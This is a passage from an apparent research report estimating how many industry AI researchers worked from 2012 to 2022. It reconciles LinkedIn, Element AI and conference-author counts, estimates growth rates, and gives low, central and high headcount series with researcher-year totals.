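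The dates of the counts explain almost none of the difference. LinkedIn's total is the largest and the oldest. Even at 50% annual growth, the workforce would only have doubled in the 21 months between LinkedIn's count and Diffbot's.

The choice between counting profiles and counting authors of papers doesn't explain the disagreement either, because author counts can also be very large. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 papers from 2000 to 2020 that a scholarly database had tagged with machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning. The papers had 1,165,913 authors, 52 times as many as Element AI found at its 21 conferences in 2018. Jurowetzki and colleagues called this number implausibly high, since only 294,000 of the people counted had more than one paper in the data, and they based most of their analysis on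 researchers whose careers they could follow for five years.

### What accounts for the gap

The counting identity can be rearranged to show what makes a count large:

**people counted = true researchers × coverage ÷ (precision × industry share × research share)**

Applying it to the lowest total would be unreliable, because Element AI never disclosed which conferences it had searched. The count of 22,400 authors at 21 conferences is more useful. Python Programming Learning Circle reports a 23% industry share, which gives about 5,150 people. If half of all industry researchers published at those conferences that year, there were about 10,300 in total.

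LinkedIn's total is 85 times as large as the author count. If LinkedIn's pool included 80% of the 10,300 industry researchers, those 8,240 people made up 0.43% of it. Industry researchers would then be 53 times as common among the authors as among LinkedIn's AI professionals. The remaining factor of 1.6 in the gap comes from coverage, which is 80% for LinkedIn and 50% for the author count.

Some of the factor of 53 must come from people who listed AI skills they didn't have. BOSS Zhipin found that nearly 30% of AI jobseekers fell far short, which suggests that about 70% of the people LinkedIn counted had the skills they listed. That would account for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 37 would come from people LinkedIn meant to count who weren't industry researchers, mostly engineers.

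| Cause of the 85-fold gap | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: whom the count was meant to include | 37 | Calculated from the authors' 23% industry share and the two guesses below |
| Precision: people who don't belong in the pool | 1.4 | A guess from one Chinese recruitment site |
| Coverage: researchers the source can't see | 1.6 | A guess for both sources |

The sizes of the factors depend on the guesses, but definition is the largest factor under any reasonable set of guesses. If only a quarter of industry researchers published at the conferences, coverage would account for a factor of 3.2, and definition and precision together for a factor of about 27.

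Two measurements support this explanation. The calculation implies that industry researchers made up 0.6% of the people who really belonged in LinkedIn's pool. Element AI's 2020 report put 1% of its own pool of technical staff in research roles, which is similar, given that LinkedIn's pool also included many hardware engineers. IndustryWeek reports that when Element AI loosened a single search of the same data, the total rose from about 22,000 to as many as 90,000. Fewer than four increases by that factor would turn 10,000 people into 1.9 million.

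### How fast industry research grew

A yearly series also needs a growth rate. The closest to a direct measurement is in Page and Heston (2020), *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, an analysis for a CSET forecasting project. They counted the LinkedIn members at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft who listed machine learning as a skill and whose job function LinkedIn classified as research. The number rose by 27% between June 2019 and June 2020. They used the same rule on both dates, and it excludes academics and most engineers. But two dates and five companies are weak evidence for growth over a decade, and Page and Heston warn against using the figures for comparisons over time.

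To cover a longer period, Page and Heston used job advertisements. The five companies' advertisements for researchers with machine-learning skills increased more than sevenfold from 2013 to 2019, or at least 38% a year. Page and Heston treat advertisements as an imperfect stand-in for research activity because, among 20 companies compared at one time, those with more researchers also advertised more research jobs. This doesn't show that staff and advertisements grew at the same rate.

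Advertisements can easily grow faster than staff. A company with 1,000 researchers that replaces 10% of them and expands by 5% in a year needs 150 hires. If it later has 2,000 researchers, replaces 10% and expands by 27%, it needs 740 hires. Its hiring has then risen almost fivefold while its staff has doubled. The 38% is therefore more likely to overstate headcount growth than to understate it.

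Over the same six years, the five companies published AI papers at a roughly constant rate. Page and Heston offer several possible reasons, including that each paper took more work or that the companies chose to publish a smaller part of their research. Either way, a count of authors probably captured a shrinking share of company researchers. The number of conference authors rose 36% from 2015 to 2018, or about 11% a year. If the share of researchers the conferences covered fell from 60% to 50% over those years, the number of researchers rose 63%, or 18% a year.

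Industry's growing share of research also makes 11% look low for companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) examines natural language processing papers with at least one author from the 100 largest technology companies. At ACL, a leading conference in the field, such papers rose from 5% of the total in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021. At EMNLP, they rose from 3% to a quarter. But companies came late to this field, and their share of papers at AI conferences overall grew far more slowly. Hagendorff and Meding found that all the growth at three machine-learning conferences came from papers written with universities, which may add only one or two company authors each.

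Only one of the growth figures starts in 2012. infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) gives AI's share of American jobs as 0.3% in 2012 and 0.8% in 2019. That is growth of 15% a year, or between 11% and 19% allowing for rounding. The figures probably describe job advertisements, because 0.8% of employed Americans would be more than 1.2 million people in AI jobs.

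| Measure | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at Microsoft and at IBM | 2010–2016 to 2017–2023 | About 0% |
| Conference authors in all sectors | 2015–2018 | 11% |
| AI's share of American jobs | 2012–2019 | 15% |
| Authors at Baidu | 2010–2016 to 2017–2023 | At least 22% |
| Machine-learning researchers at five companies | 2019–2020 | 27% |
| All staff at DeepMind | 2014–2022 | About 37% |
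| Advertisements for researchers at the five companies | 2013–2019 | At least 38% |
| All staff at OpenAI | 2016–January 2023 | 39% |
| People on LinkedIn with a doctorate and AI skills | 2018–2019 | 66% |

The figures for Microsoft, IBM and Baidu come from Cottier and colleagues, who compared the average number of publishing authors in the two periods. Baidu's average rose from under 50 a year to over 200. The later averages are too low for all three companies because the database lost a main source in 2021.

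The fastest-growing laboratories were tiny or did not exist at the start of the period, while Microsoft and IBM had large research divisions long before 2012. An industry-wide rate therefore has to weight each company by its size. If half of all industry researchers worked at laboratories growing by 38% a year and half at laboratories that weren't growing, the total would rise by 19% in a year. A rate of about 20% is also between the 11% for authors and the 27% for researchers at the five companies, and close to the 18% implied by falling coverage. The 20% figure is a judgement, and any rate between 11% and 38% is possible.

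### Three series for 2012 to 2022

Each series below starts from one year with usable evidence and extends backward and forward from that year at a constant rate. The low series covers researchers at a few large laboratories, the central series covers industry researchers as a whole, and the high series adds engineers.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 5,050 people in the research teams of six large companies and at OpenAI | 5,150 industry authors at 21 conferences | 477,956 people in Element AI's talent pool |
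| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Adjustment | Multiply by 57%, the share of scientists among DeepMind's staff in 2017 | Divide by 50%, for researchers who did not publish there | Multiply by 39%, for research and engineering roles together |
| Result | 2,900 | 10,300 | 186,000 |
| Growth per year | 16%, from the sum of the laboratories with known staff | 20% | 15%, from AI's share of American jobs |

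The results are average headcounts for each year.

| Year | Low | Central | High | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,400 | 3,400 | 61,000 | None; extrapolated |
| 2013 | 1,600 | 4,100 | 70,000 | None; extrapolated |
| 2014 | 1,900 | 5,000 | 80,000 | DeepMind's staff only; extrapolated |
| 2015 | 2,200 | 6,000 | 92,000 | Conference authors in all sectors |
| 2016 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 106,000 | Staff of DeepMind and OpenAI |
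| 2017 | 2,900 | 8,600 | 122,000 | Research teams of six companies |
| 2018 | 3,400 | 10,300 | 141,000 | Conference authors in industry |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 12,400 | 162,000 | Growth at five companies from June |
| 2020 | 4,500 | 14,800 | 186,000 | Element AI's roles; growth at five companies to June |
| 2021 | 5,300 | 17,800 | 214,000 | DeepMind's staff only; extrapolated |
| 2022 | 6,100 | 21,400 | 246,000 | Staff of DeepMind and OpenAI |
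| **Sum** | **36,000** | **111,000** | **1,480,000** | |

The low series is too low for the whole industry. It gives 3,400 researchers in 2018, when about 5,150 company authors published at the conferences Element AI counted. Even a generous allowance for interns and engineers among those authors would hardly close the gap. The series works better as an estimate for the largest laboratories. The 57% is also uncertain, because DeepMind's mix of staff may have differed from that of a research division at IBM or Microsoft, where some teams did not work on AI.

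The central series depends most on the assumption that half of industry researchers published at the conferences. Nobody has measured that share. Using the 40% implied by *GATE* instead would raise every figure in the series by a quarter. That 40% could be too low, because it compares authors in 2019 with researchers in 2025, and the field grew in between. It could also be too high for companies, because it includes academics, who have more reason to publish.

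Element AI's 2020 count of about 4,800 people in industry research roles is a third of the central figure for that year. The two figures would agree if 5.5% of the people Element AI placed in its engineering category were actually researchers.

Readers who want to count every AI engineer can use the high series as an upper limit on research labour. Element AI built the pool from what people wrote about themselves on social media, so it shares the errors of other profile counts. Its early years are especially doubtful because many of the 61,000 people it gives for 2012 would have been building search engines or advertising systems with older methods, and few would have called that work AI.

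### From headcounts to researcher-years

If every person in a series did research full time, the researcher-years for the whole period would simply be the sum of the yearly headcounts. With *N* people in 2022 and a constant yearly growth factor *r* (1.2 for growth of 20%), the headcount was *N*/*r* in 2021, *N*/*r*² in 2020, and so on back to *N*/*r*¹⁰ in 2012. These eleven terms form a geometric series, which adds up to:

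**total = N × (1 − r⁻¹¹) ÷ (1 − 1/r)**

The table gives the total for 10,000 people in 2022.

| Growth per year | Headcount in 2012 | Total researcher-years | Share worked in 2022 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 51,900 | 19% |
| 30% | 700 | 40,900 | 24% |
| 50% | 170 | 29,700 | 34% |

Faster growth lowers the total because it means fewer people in the earlier years, but raising the growth rate from 20% to 50% reduces the total by a factor of only 1.75. The three series differ by a factor of about 40, almost entirely because they count different groups of people.

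The best evidence for the central series comes from 2018, not 2022. Starting from the middle of the period makes the total even less sensitive to the assumed growth rate, because a higher rate raises the estimates after 2018 and lowers those before it.

| Growth per year, with 10,300 researchers in 2018 | Headcount in 2022 | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 15,600 | 108,000 |
| 20% | 21,400 | 111,000 |
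| 27% | 26,800 | 117,000 |
| 38% | 37,400 | 132,000 |

Going from the lowest plausible growth rate to the highest changes the total by 22%, although it more than doubles the headcount for 2022. Coverage has a far larger effect. The central total falls to 74,000 if 75% of industry researchers published at the conferences in 2018, and rises to 222,000 if only 25% did. A better measurement of how many company researchers never publish would therefore improve the total more than a complete yearly series of staff growth would.

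The lack of evidence for 2012 to 2014 matters little because those years account for only 11% of the central total. Halving all three headcounts would lower the total by less than 6%. The years after 2018 matter much more, as they account for 60%. If growth was 20% up to 2018 and 38% afterwards, the total would be about 143,000.

No source for the period measures how much of their time researchers spent on research. If they spent three quarters of a normal working year on it, the central total drops from 111,000 to 83,000. Year-end headcounts would also need converting to yearly averages. At 20% annual growth, a year-end count is about 9% higher than the average for the year, and at 50% growth about 22% higher.

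### Published estimates of research labour

Several recent models of AI progress quantify research labour, but they measure something narrower or broader than the industry's researchers between 2012 and 2022. Whitfill and Wu have the longest record of staff at AI laboratories. It covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Through 2021, it therefore describes at most two fast-growing laboratories, and it counts all their staff, not just researchers.

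*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* covers the whole period, using the number of Americans employed as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". Growth in that occupation has slowed substantially since 2000, while AI research in companies has expanded. The paper acknowledges that the occupation is too broad but argues that this does not matter if AI researchers are a constant share of it. A constant share is hard to believe for a decade in which AI's share of American jobs more than doubled. The paper itself concludes that AI's share of computing probably rose, because the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

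It is unclear which year GATE's figure of 50,000 researchers describes, because GATE assumes it for 2025 but bases it on an author count for 2019. Applying the 23% industry share gives 11,500 industry researchers, which is close to the central figure of 12,400 for 2019 but only about half of the 21,400 for 2022. Even the match for 2019 is weak support, because both numbers rely on the same share and on similar guesses about people who don't publish. GATE also lists starting research spending of $10 billion a year, twice what it calculates from salaries. At the same salary, the larger sum would pay for 100,000 researchers, about 23,000 of them in industry.

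Davidson's proxies for growth in the AI research workforce ranged from 3% to 21% a year, and the central series grows at a rate near the top of that range. The proxies also covered academics, so a higher rate for companies is to be expected.

Estimates of growth after 2022 are several times higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research inputs grow by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. It bases this on OpenAI's headcount and on growth of roughly 140% a year in laboratories' headcounts since ChatGPT's release. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier laboratories' staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but caution that employee numbers do not necessarily track researcher numbers.

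The later rates can't be projected backwards. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023. If its staff had grown 2.4-fold each year until then, it would have had two employees at the end of 2016, when its tax return listed 52.
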